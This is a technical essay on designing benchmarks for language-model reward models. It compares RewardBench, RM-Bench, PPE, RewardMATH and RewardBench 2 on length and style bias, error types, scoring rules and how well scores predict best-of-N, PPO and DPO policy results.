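The mathematics part of RewardBench is the clearest example of a mismatch. People wrote the chosen solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the rejected ones. Kim and colleagues found that the human solutions average 218.9 tokens (word fragments), partly because their writers did some steps without writing them down. Machine-written solutions, which include each step, average 407.1 tokens.

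One problem is to find the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution gives the correct answer, 900, in two lines. GPT-4's solution has eight numbered steps, miscounts the factors of 2 in 240 and ends with 225. A reward model can rank this pair correctly by checking the factors, but it can also do so by scoring short answers or textbook notation higher.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions, then compared reward models' accuracy on the original and rewritten versions. The last column of the table gives the share of problems solved when each reward model chose among 64 answers from the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

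| Reward model | Human solution against GPT-4 | Rewritten solution against GPT-4 | Rewritten solution against a mix of models | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 42.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 68.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 52.8% |

The OpenAssistant model ties for third of 14 models on the original pairs but comes last under best-of-64. The Qwen model is 11th on the original pairs but second under best-of-64. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy on the original pairs and best-of-64 results is only 0.18.

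Kim and colleagues suspect a length bias in the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy fell by 75 points although the wrong answers stayed the same. It also scored human solutions above other models' wrong answers in nearly 80% of pairs, but did no better than chance once GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions. Some feature of the human solutions raises their scores, possibly their brevity or notation.

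### What rewriting the solutions changed

Rewriting made the benchmark a much better predictor of γ, which measures how far a reward model's best-of-N choices fall short of the gold reward's. With verified correctness as the gold reward and MetaMATH as the policy, r² rose from 0.032 to 0.179 for wrong answers from GPT-4, from 0.117 to 0.497 for those from Gemma 2 27B, and from 0.285 to 0.683 for those from Qwen1.5 7B.

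Each of these figures is uncertain because it is based on only 14 reward models. The 95% interval for an r² of 0.497 is about 0.08 to 0.81. However, r² rose for all six sources of wrong answers that Kim and colleagues tried, and with both of their policies. These comparisons aren't independent, since they share the same reward models and problems, but the whole pattern is unlikely to be chance.

It is less clear that length was the reason. GPT-4o was told to "regenerate your own solution" and to work step by step, so the author, the wording and the number of explicit steps changed along with the length. For the 240k problem, the rewritten solution still has two steps and is only slightly longer than the original, because GPT-4o mostly turned notation into sentences. Reward models learn largely from language models' answers, and that alone may make their scores less reliable on terse textbook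 mathematics.

A designer could separate these explanations without generating new answers by sorting the existing pairs by difference in length and computing r² separately for well-matched and badly matched pairs. This would show how much length matters when the writers of the answers stay the same. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison.

GPT-4's wrong answers remained a poor test even after the rewriting, with an r² of 0.179. Kim and colleagues cite a length gap that was still substantial. These answers are also less coherent than those of ordinary chat models, which gives a reward model another easy clue. GRM-Gemma-2B preferred the rewritten solution in 98.4% of pairs with GPT-4's answers, but in only 42.8% of pairs with answers from a mix of models.

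### Scoring by length alone

A simple way to detect a length shortcut in a benchmark is to test a scorer that always picks the longer answer. Frick and colleagues included one as a baseline in PPE. On pairs of right and wrong answers from the same model, it picks the right answer 46% of the time on average across the five correctness tests, close to the 50% expected by chance. On the human votes, it scores 59.8%, higher than five of the 13 reward models.

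Preferring the longer answer scores 46% on average, but only 31% on MBPP-Plus, the coding test. Preferring the shorter answer on that test would therefore score about 69%, higher than 14 of the 15 reward models and language-model judges in the same comparison. Taking both answers from one model removes differences between models, but a model's wrong programs can still be longer than its right ones.

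Whether to correct for a length difference between right and wrong answers depends on how the reward model will be used. If a policy's wrong programs tend to be longer, the same pattern will appear among its best-of-16 candidates, so a reward model that prefers short programs will choose better ones. Under PPO, however, the policy can earn the same reward by writing shorter programs that are no more correct. For a benchmark meant to predict PPO results, it makes sense to select pairs so that the right answer is the longer one about half the time. This brings the length-only scorer to about 50% accuracy without rewriting any answers.

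Human votes are harder to deal with, because many users may really prefer longer answers. Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on the votes where the shorter answer won. On these, Eurus-RM-7B falls from 62.0% overall to 39.8%, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rises from 59.3% to 62.7%. Nemotron seems to favor long answers much less, yet the policy trained with it had the lowest Arena Score of the nine. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on these votes correlates at −0.36 with Arena Score. The 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.40, so favoring long answers less may make no difference or even help. But these results show no sign that it brings the policy more votes, and a designer who wants to predict votes should be careful about removing every effect of length.

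### The RM-Bench grid

A designer can vary style deliberately instead of matching it, as *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote the right and wrong answers, except for the harmful ones, which came from a model without safeguards. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

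Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives a 3 × 3 grid for each prompt:

- Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style.
- Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does.

A reward model that ignores content and always prefers the more elaborate answer would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average over the grid would be 50%, the same as guessing, so a preference based only on style would give it no advantage.

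In October 2024 the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave it 4.48. A wrong answer, identical except that "entanglement" replaced "superposition", got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

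Liu and colleagues describe the link between RM-Bench and policy performance as strong, but their evidence is thin. They compared the scores of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the performance of the four policies trained against them with PPO. The Pearson correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values imply 12 data points, presumably one for each policy in mathematics, code and safety. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. Their stated reason was that code answers usually share a style, but the choice gave them an extra chance to find a good fit.

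RM-Bench predicts best-of-N results better in more recent data. Malik and colleagues published RM-Bench scores for the 14 reward models already used here to compare PPE, RewardBench 2 and RewardBench. The correlation between these scores and best-of-16 results is 0.81, with an interval of about 0.48 to 0.94. This is close to PPE's 0.85 and well above RewardBench's 0.43. As with PPE, shared prompts may have raised the correlation, because RM-Bench takes prompts from MATH, AlpacaEval and a version of HumanEval, which also supply prompts for the best-of-16 tests.

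But the style variants may not be what makes RM-Bench work. Kim and colleagues rebuilt its grid with three correct and three incorrect GPT-4o versions of a solution, which gave an r² of 0.408. When they kept only the three same-style comparisons, r² was 0.340. The six comparisons across styles therefore added 0.068, far less than the gain from replacing the wrong answers with ones from a variety of models.

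One reason is that rewriting one wrong answer in three styles repeats the same mistake. Kim and colleagues measured variety as one minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the answers. Variety was 0.0056 for the restyled wrong answers and 0.0265 for wrong answers from different models, nearly five times as much.

The styles may also differ more than a policy's own answers do. In RM-Bench's chat section, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown versions 423. A policy that answers the same question 16 times will rarely produce such a range, so a style preference that shows up in the grid may hardly affect which of the 16 answers the reward model picks. The preference matters more under PPO, which can move the policy toward the favored style. The grid is most useful as a separate check before PPO, with the easy and hard accuracies reported side by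 side, because a large gap between them suggests a style bias that the average doesn't show.

### Natural and induced errors

Designers mainly get wrong answers either by sampling a model repeatedly and keeping the incorrect answers, or by telling a model to make a mistake. RM-Bench uses sampling for mathematics and code, but for chat it prompts GPT-4o to insert false statements into correct answers.

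Frick and colleagues argue for using natural errors, which they call "unforced". Altering a good answer or changing the prompt lets the designer influence what errors look like and where they occur. A reward model could learn to detect these alterations but still miss the mistakes it will encounter in training.

Malik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They built versions of their factuality domain with only natural errors, with errors requested by a system prompt, and with both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, and they conclude that reward models are good at detecting induced errors.

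The examples make this plausible. One rejected answer in the factuality domain says that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which looks like something a model made up because it was told to include an error. The GPT-4 solution to the 240k problem contains the kind of mistake a model makes when asked for a correct answer. Every later step follows correctly from the miscounted factors, so nothing else in the solution reveals the error.

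Harder pairs don't necessarily predict policy quality better, and Malik and colleagues don't report how well each version predicted best-of-16 results. The Focus domain, where all the wrong answers are induced, had the weakest correlation in the ten-model comparison, but that may be because of the skill it tests. The main argument for natural errors is therefore that they resemble what the reward model will have to judge.

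Strong models, however, make few natural errors on many prompts. Malik and colleagues kept induced errors in more than half of their factuality items because natural errors alone would have left too few items. A reasonable compromise is to use natural errors where sampling produces them, fill the gaps with induced ones and report accuracy on each kind separately. A reward model that does well only on induced errors is a poor candidate for filtering or training.

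### How good each answer should be

Two answers can match in length and style and still be so far apart in quality that the pair is useless. Suppose that reward model A's scores equal true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that B's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. How often each orders a pair correctly depends on the quality gap:

| Quality gap | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Difference |
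|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 53.8% | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 76.0% | 9.6 points |
| 4.0 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.8 points |

A benchmark best separates two reward models when the quality gap between right and wrong answers is moderate, because both models are close to guessing when the gap is tiny and nearly perfect when it is huge.

The quality level of the responses matters too. In an experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, researchers collected many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and divided the ranking into bins. For every combination of bins, they drew 64 test sets, with the chosen response from one bin and the rejected response from another, and averaged the correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio.

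The best combination of chosen and rejected responses depended on how the policy used the reward model. The correlation was highest with medium-quality chosen responses and poor rejected ones for best-of-N, and with top-quality chosen responses and medium-quality rejected ones for PPO.

The researchers attribute this to how hard each method optimizes. PPO moves the policy toward responses that the gold model ranks highly, so after some training the reward model mostly has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. Recognizing terrible responses matters less because the policy seldom produces them. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so its candidates still include ordinary and poor responses.

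The explanation is convincing for PPO but less so for best-of-N, because the experiment used N = 1,280. That many candidates include plenty of excellent responses, so one might expect ranking those well to matter most. Perhaps the largest losses instead come from poor responses that the proxy badly overrates, and pairs of middling and poor responses are well suited to detecting those errors. An experiment with N = 16 would be more informative for developers who filter answers, since few of them generate 1,280 per prompt.

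The result also shows only the direction of the effect, because the ten reward models were so similar and the PPO runs had no KL penalty to keep the policies near their starting point. With a penalty, the most useful pairs for PPO would probably be somewhat more like those for best-of-N.

For a benchmark meant to guide filtering, a designer could rank a few dozen responses from models at about the policy's level, then take the chosen response from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from near the bottom. For PPO, the chosen response should come from the top and the rejected one from the middle. If the starting policy rarely writes anything excellent, stronger models or checkpoints from an earlier PPO run can supply the top responses. In mathematics and code, where a program marks answers only as right or wrong, the nearest equivalent to PPO's mid-ranked rejected response is probably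 a wrong answer that fails at a late step, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Pairs for PPO also need more careful labeling, because people disagree more often about which of two good answers is better. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the 9.6-point difference between reward models A and B shrinks to 7.7 points. If 25% are wrong, it shrinks to 4.8 points, and the designer needs roughly four times as many prompts to detect it.

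## How many candidates to compare and how to score them

Even a well-matched pair tests a reward model against only one wrong answer. In best-of-16 sampling, a single overrated wrong answer can outscore every right one, and a pair is unlikely to include that answer. Many benchmarks since RewardBench therefore give each prompt more than two responses. Their designers have to decide how many to include and how to combine the scores into one number.

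### Three ways to score a set of responses

Suppose a policy writes six answers to a mathematics problem, three of them right, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Correct? | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | No | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | No | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 | No | 0.1 | −0.3 |

One-to-many accuracy is the share of prompts on which the chosen response outscores every rejected one. If answer 1 is the chosen response, A passes because it scores answer 1 at 3.0 and the others at 2.2, 1.7 and 0.1. B fails because it scores answer 4 higher than answer 1. When a prompt has several chosen responses, Kim and colleagues require all of them to outscore all the rejected ones. Both reward models fail here under that rule.

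The matrix score gives partial credit by averaging the results of all the chosen-versus-rejected comparisons, nine in this example. A wins three with answer 1 and one each with answers 2 and 3, so it scores 5/9, or 56%. B wins six, so it scores 67%.

The best-of-K curve, which Frick and colleagues use in PPE, simulates filtering. For each K, it gives the average correctness of the answer that the reward model picks from K randomly drawn answers. There are 15 ways to draw two of the six answers. Reward model A picks a correct answer in eight of them and B in nine, so their values at K = 2 are 0.53 and 0.60.

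| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Reward model B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Best available answer | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PPE has 32 responses per prompt, so its curves run to K = 32. Three numbers summarize each curve:

- The maximum is the highest point on the curve, which is 1.00 for A and 0.60 for B.
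- The end score is the value at the largest K, which is 1.00 for A and 0 for B.
- The error is the squared difference between the correctness of the pick and that of the best available answer, averaged over all draws and all values of K. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is how often the reward model picks a wrong answer although a right one is available. It is 0.19 for A and 0.53 for B.

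B's curve falls after K = 2 because larger draws are more likely to include answer 4. This is a small example of overoptimization, and reporting only the curve's maximum would miss most of it. Frick and colleagues found the same shape in real data from the coding test MBPP-Plus, where many reward models picked worse answers as K grew.

A therefore scores higher on one-to-many accuracy and on all three summaries of the curve, while B has the higher matrix score. B's only error is ranking a wrong answer first, whereas A ranks a right answer first but orders the rest poorly.

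The label "best-of-N" can be confusing. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, includes a "best-of-N" test alongside pairs, and Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 as having a best-of-4 format. Outside its Ties domain, RewardBench 2 has one right answer per prompt, but a policy's own samples may contain several or none. If answer 2 were the chosen response in the example, A would fail the one-to-many test even though it picks a right answer from the full set. RM@k, a measure listed in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), does use sampled responses. It is the result when the reward model picks from k of them, which is one point on a best-of-K curve.

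### What random guessing scores

A reward model that gives random scores orders a pair correctly 50% of the time. With more candidates, the chosen response is equally likely to rank anywhere, so random one-to-many accuracy is 25% for one right answer among four and 10% for one among ten. With three chosen and three rejected responses, it is 5%, because only one of the 20 arrangements puts all three chosen responses on top. The random matrix score averages 50% regardless of the number of responses.

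Malik and colleagues chose four responses partly because random guessing then scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. The lower baseline leaves more room for reward models to improve and makes scores on very hard domains easier to interpret. A score of 40% on precise instruction following, for example, is well above chance with four candidates but would be below chance with two.

Scores can also fall below chance. In one of Kim and colleagues' designs with nine wrong answers, where chance is 10%, GRM-Gemma-2B scored 5.0%, Beaver 7.2% and the small OpenAssistant model 7.0%. With about 500 problems, GRM-Gemma-2B's result is more than three standard errors below chance, so it was probably not scoring answers at random but rewarding some feature of the wrong ones.

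A benchmark needs a rule for tied scores. If the chosen response has to score strictly higher than the others, a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 gets 0%, which is worse than random. This matters most for language models that grade each answer on a coarse scale. Counting a tie for first place among m responses, including the chosen one, as 1/m of a success would bring the judge that gives every answer a 7 up to the random baseline. That is a fairer result, because its ratings don't distinguish between the answers.

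Reward models that score each step need a rule for combining the scores. Multiplying them penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a ten-step one gets 0.60. Kim and colleagues use the geometric mean, which gives both solutions 0.95. This choice matters more with nine wrong answers than with one, because nine are more likely to include a very short one.

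### Sensitivity to small differences

One-to-many accuracy can magnify small differences between good reward models. Suppose two reward models have pairwise accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95, and each comparison is independent. Against nine rejected answers, they would score 0.90⁹ and 0.95⁹, or about 0.387 and 0.630, so the gap between them would grow from 5 percentage points to 24.

The random error grows too, but by less. With 500 prompts, and with the two scores treated as separate samples, the gap is about 3 standard errors for single pairs and about 8 for one-to-nine accuracy. But this comparison favors the larger sets, because they contain 5,000 responses instead of 1,000. With 5,000 responses, single pairs would cover 2,500 prompts, and the gap would be about 6.7 standard errors.

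Under the same assumption, the matrix score would do better than either. Averaging all nine comparisons on each of the 500 prompts gives 4,500 independent results and a gap of about 9 standard errors. One-to-many accuracy discards information because a reward model gets the same zero on a prompt whether it loses one of the nine comparisons or all of them.

For weak reward models, one-to-many accuracy can be less sensitive than single-pair accuracy, because scores near zero separate models as poorly as scores near 100%. Pairwise accuracies of 0.60 and 0.65 would become 0.010 and 0.021 against nine rejected answers. On 500 prompts, that gap is 1.4 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for single pairs.

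Real comparisons aren't independent, for two reasons. First, all nine involve the same chosen response, so a reward model that underrates that response will probably get several comparisons wrong at once. The effect of sharing a response can be large. Nine independent coin flips would all succeed only 0.2% of the time, but random scores put the chosen response first 10% of the time. Second, prompts differ in difficulty. If pairwise accuracy is 100% on half of the prompts and 80% on the other half, it averages 90%, but one-to-nine accuracy is 57% instead of 39%, even if the comparisons within each prompt are independent.

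Kim and colleagues' data show the same thing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ordered 88.9% of single pairs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would rank the correct answer above all nine wrong ones 35% of the time, but it did so 59.4% of the time. Skywork-Reward 8B ordered 68.9% of pairs correctly and ranked the correct answer first 20.1% of the time, when independence would predict 3.5%.

The gain in sensitivity therefore varies with which reward models are compared. InternLM2-7B led Skywork-Reward 8B by 6 points on single pairs and by 17 points against nine wrong answers, so the gap grew from about 2 standard errors to about 6. But the two strongest reward models in the study were 2.8 points apart on single pairs and 4.3 points apart against nine wrong answers, and the gap was about 1.4 standard errors both times.

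### More responses or more prompts

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested whether extra responses per prompt improve the prediction of policy results. It compared test sets with two responses per prompt to sets with five, drawing 64 versions of each. With five responses, accuracy is the average over all ten possible pairs, and the gold reward model decides which response in each pair is better. This measure is much closer to a matrix score than to one-to-many accuracy.

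| Measure | Spearman correlation, best-of-N | Spearman correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Best-of-5, five responses | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| ξ correlation, five responses | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

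Extra responses raised the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, but they cut the spread between versions of the test set by more than half. A designer builds only one version, so the main benefit of extra responses is a lower risk that this version happens to have a low correlation.

The choice of ranking measure made little difference. The ξ correlation, a rank statistic published in 2020, did slightly better than the usual ones, but all measures based on the order or size of the scores fell between 0.65 and 0.69. Only calibration error did badly. It measures whether the gaps between scores match the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, and a reward model can order responses perfectly even if its gaps are all too large.

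Five responses per prompt take more resources than two, so the researchers also compared test sets with the same total number of responses. Using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts generally gave a higher correlation. The advantage shrank as the test set grew, with little left to gain beyond about 5,500 responses. Adding responses also helped when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced Llama as the policy.

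The result changes when people have to label the responses. The researchers simulated annotators who compared two responses at a time and sometimes made mistakes. When the gold rewards differed by 0.5, for instance, an annotator preferred the better response only 73% of the time. A sorting algorithm ranked the responses from these judgments, and the researchers measured labeling effort by the number of comparisons.

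With this fixed annotation budget, extra responses still helped under best-of-N, but the benefit soon faded when the budget was small. Under PPO they brought no significant gain. The reason is probably that sorting uses many comparisons. Ranking five responses takes up to seven comparisons even with an efficient method, so 700 comparisons are enough to label 700 separate pairs or to rank five responses for each of about 100 prompts. The rankings yield 1,000 pairs, but these cover a seventh as many prompts, and one wrong verdict during sorting can put several pairs in the wrong order.

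Whether to add responses or prompts therefore depends on where the labels come from. Sampling many responses per prompt makes sense if a program can check the answers, because each label then costs almost nothing. When people vote on pairs, new prompts are usually a better use of the labeling budget, especially for a benchmark meant to predict PPO results. All of this evidence comes from ten very similar reward models, so the gains may differ in size for public ones.

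### RewardMATH and the fall from 95% to 30%

The best-known test with many wrong answers is RewardMATH. Kim, Kang and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), seven months before their study of overoptimization. They objected that RewardBench relies on a single comparison per problem, which may be an isolated case. Each of RewardMATH's 483 problems has one correct solution, which is a machine rewrite of the human solution, and nine incorrect ones. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), the incorrect solutions come at random from a pool of 14 models.

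Scores fell dramatically. *AceMath* (2024) contrasts accuracies above 95% on the mathematics part of RewardBench with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Kim and colleagues' later data make it possible to divide up this fall for Skywork-Reward 8B:

| Chosen solution | Rejected solutions | Accuracy | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One by GPT-4 | 97.8% | 50% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 | 98.1% | 50% |
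| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a mix of models | 68.9% | 50% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from a mix of models | 43.1% | 25% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from a mix of models | 20.1% | 10% |

More realistic wrong answers lowered the reward model's score from 98% to 69%. A stricter test, which only added more wrong answers, lowered it further to 20%, still about twice the random baseline.

The project page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, reports that the OpenAssistant model was near the top in RewardBench mathematics but scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver, which had come last on RewardBench. In the later data, with the same one-to-nine format, the two score 7.0% and 7.2%, a difference of about one problem. That difference is too small to rank the two models, though the OpenAssistant model's sharp drop is real. Most language models used as judges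 scored close to zero, largely because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade.

A judge that compares two answers at a time needs nine comparisons per problem to complete a one-to-nine test. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead draws one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each of its 483 problems, which restores the 50% baseline. Frick and colleagues likewise added pairs to PPE because language-model judges can't easily compare 32 responses. A benchmark with many candidates can always supply pairs, so it doesn't have to exclude these judges.

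### Three or nine wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' 2025 study compares the formats most directly. The table gives the r² between 14 reward models' benchmark scores and γ, which measures how far their best-of-N picks fall short of the best ones. The gold reward is verified correctness, and all rejected solutions come from a mix of models.

| Format and scoring rule | MetaMATH policy | Llama 3 policy |
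|---|---|---|
| One chosen, one rejected: accuracy | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| One chosen, three rejected: accuracy | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| One chosen, nine rejected: accuracy | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| One chosen, nine rejected: matrix score | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| Three chosen, three rejected: accuracy | 0.943 | 0.841 |
| Three chosen, three rejected: matrix score | 0.892 | 0.711 |

Increasing the number of wrong answers from one to three helped more than increasing it from three to nine. Using three chosen and three rejected responses did at least as well as using one chosen and nine rejected, and required scoring six responses instead of ten. But the extra answers have to contain different mistakes. When GPT-4o's restyled versions of one wrong solution replaced the three varied ones, r² with γ fell from 0.915 to 0.214 for the MetaMATH policy, below the 0.820 for a single answer from the varied mix.

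Strict accuracy, with one or several chosen responses, beat the matrix score in every case. This is partly because a reward model gets a low γ by picking right answers from large sets, so only the top of its ranking affects γ. Strict accuracy is also sensitive to a single overrated answer near the top.

The matrix scores that the paper lists for the one-to-nine comparison may be mislabeled. A matrix score is an average over nine pairs, so it should be close to the accuracy on a single random pair, but the score listed for each reward model is 15 to 26 points lower. The listed scores also give an r² of 0.933 with γ for the MetaMATH policy, instead of the published 0.854. They look like mean reciprocal ranks, a measure that RewardMATH also uses, which gives 1 point if the chosen response comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. If so, the published 0.854 may still be correct for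 the matrix score, and the mean reciprocal rank predicts γ about as well as strict accuracy does.

The three-to-three scores don't have that problem, and they can be compared with the results of policies that used the reward models. The r² values below are calculated from the published scores. The best-of-64 columns cover 14 reward models, and the PPO columns cover ten for MetaMATH and nine for Llama 3.

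| Scoring rule | Best-of-64, MetaMATH | Best-of-64, Llama 3 | PPO, MetaMATH | PPO, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one accuracy | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| One-to-nine accuracy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three-to-three accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Three-to-three matrix score | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Strict accuracy predicted best-of-64 results better, and the matrix score predicted PPO results better, as Kim and colleagues also found. The pattern holds for both policies. However, the matrix score's advantage under PPO is plausible but not established, because with ten reward models, the 95% interval for an r² of 0.83 is about 0.44 to 0.96, and the two PPO experiments share seven reward models.

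Kim and colleagues argue that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking. PPO raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers that of the others, so the policy learns from every response it samples. The matrix score similarly reflects the whole set.

The small table of scores suggests a limit to this explanation. Suppose the starting policy writes each of the six answers equally often. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). With a heavy penalty (β = 5), the policy is right 54% of the time with reward model B and 52% with A, so the matrix score picks the better reward model. With a light penalty (β = 0.5), it is right 40% of the time with B and 79% with A, because the policy concentrates more on the highest-scoring answer, which is wrong for B.

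Kim and colleagues ran PPO with a KL penalty and a low learning rate. In longer or less constrained runs, the top of the ranking should matter more and the matrix score might lose its advantage, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Code and safety

Kim and colleagues also tried the three-to-three format with the matrix score outside mathematics. They took prompts from the code and safety datasets that RewardBench draws on, and collected responses from five models for code and nine for safety. They then had nine reward models choose among 16 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For code, they measured the share of MBPP+ problems solved. For safety, they measured whether the chosen response correctly complied or refused on 200 prompts from WildGuardTest, half of them harmful.

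For code, the new design correlated more strongly with the outcome than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, the new design's r² was not significant, although its Spearman correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety outcome. Kim and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize beyond mathematics.

The safety results are too weak to support that conclusion. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 is about −0.11 to 0.90. GPT-4o-mini also judged both the benchmark's safety responses and the outcome, so part of the agreement could come from applying the same standard for a proper refusal to both. The code result is more convincing because programs checked the answers.

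Neither test isolates the effect of the number of candidates, because the new design not only has several right and several wrong answers but also differs from the older benchmarks in which models wrote the responses and how closely right and wrong answers match. The tests also used the matrix score to predict best-of-16 results, although strict accuracy had done better at this in mathematics. Reporting both scores on the same responses would have shown whether that finding holds for code.

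### Scores that predicted DPO results

In PPE, Frick and colleagues used a third kind of outcome, user votes on policies they had trained with DPO. Among the measures based on verified correctness, plain pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted the votes better than the maximum, end score and error of the best-of-K curves did.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For a single prompt without ties, this is exactly the matrix score, so A's AUC in the example is 5/9. Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes it less misleading to compare answers to different prompts. Their pairwise accuracy estimates the matrix score from five random pairs per prompt. Both measures that did well therefore average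 over many ordinary comparisons, as the matrix score does.

Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-K summaries may be less relevant to DPO because it is off-policy, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses. They add that these summaries may be more helpful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

This is reasonable, but the way they built the training data is partial evidence against it. The chosen response in each DPO pair was the one the reward model scored highest among 16, so a wrong answer overrated enough to rank first would enter the training data. The end score would presumably detect such errors. A simpler possibility is that the curves measure correctness while the outcome was a popular vote, and with nine reward models the differences between measures could be chance.

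The human-preference part of PPE shows more clearly how combining results can hide errors that matter in training. Besides measuring accuracy on individual votes, Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses, then compared that ranking with the one from human votes. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with how well the DPO-trained policies did. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, yet its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human one. Each language model appears in about 1,600 responses, so errors on individual answers mostly cancel out in the ranking, but they don't in training, where the policy learns from individual answers.

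### Choosing a score for the intended use

For filtering, the natural score is the final value on a best-of-K curve, where K is the number of samples developers will draw. This requires many responses per prompt and an easy way to check them. Where that is impractical, strict accuracy with three chosen and three rejected responses is a good substitute. A prompt with only one acceptable answer can have one chosen and three rejected responses, as in RewardBench 2.

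For DPO, and for PPO with a strong KL penalty or few steps, the matrix score or plain pairwise accuracy has predicted policy quality better so far. Before a long PPO run, a developer should also check strict accuracy and how far the best-of-K curve falls from its maximum to its end. A reward model like B has a good matrix score but makes a bad mistake among the responses it scores highest, and a long run is likely to push the policy toward such responses.

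Designers don't have to choose one measure in advance, because all of these measures can be calculated from the same stored rewards. If they publish the reward for every response, developers can calculate whichever measure fits their use. Publishing the rewards would also have made it easy to check the possibly mislabeled column in Kim and colleagues' results.

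## Checking the benchmark against trained policies, and what accuracy misses

A benchmark still has to predict the quality of trained policies, however well its designer chooses the responses and the scoring rule. Best-of-N results can't show whether it does, because best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore trained policies with 17 of their own reward models and published every result, along with each reward model's scores on four other tests.

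### Seventeen PPO runs

Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used the prompts from Tulu's preference data. The researchers measured the policies on nine tests and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The starting policy averages 54.1 on these tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averages 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
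|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or on Tulu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
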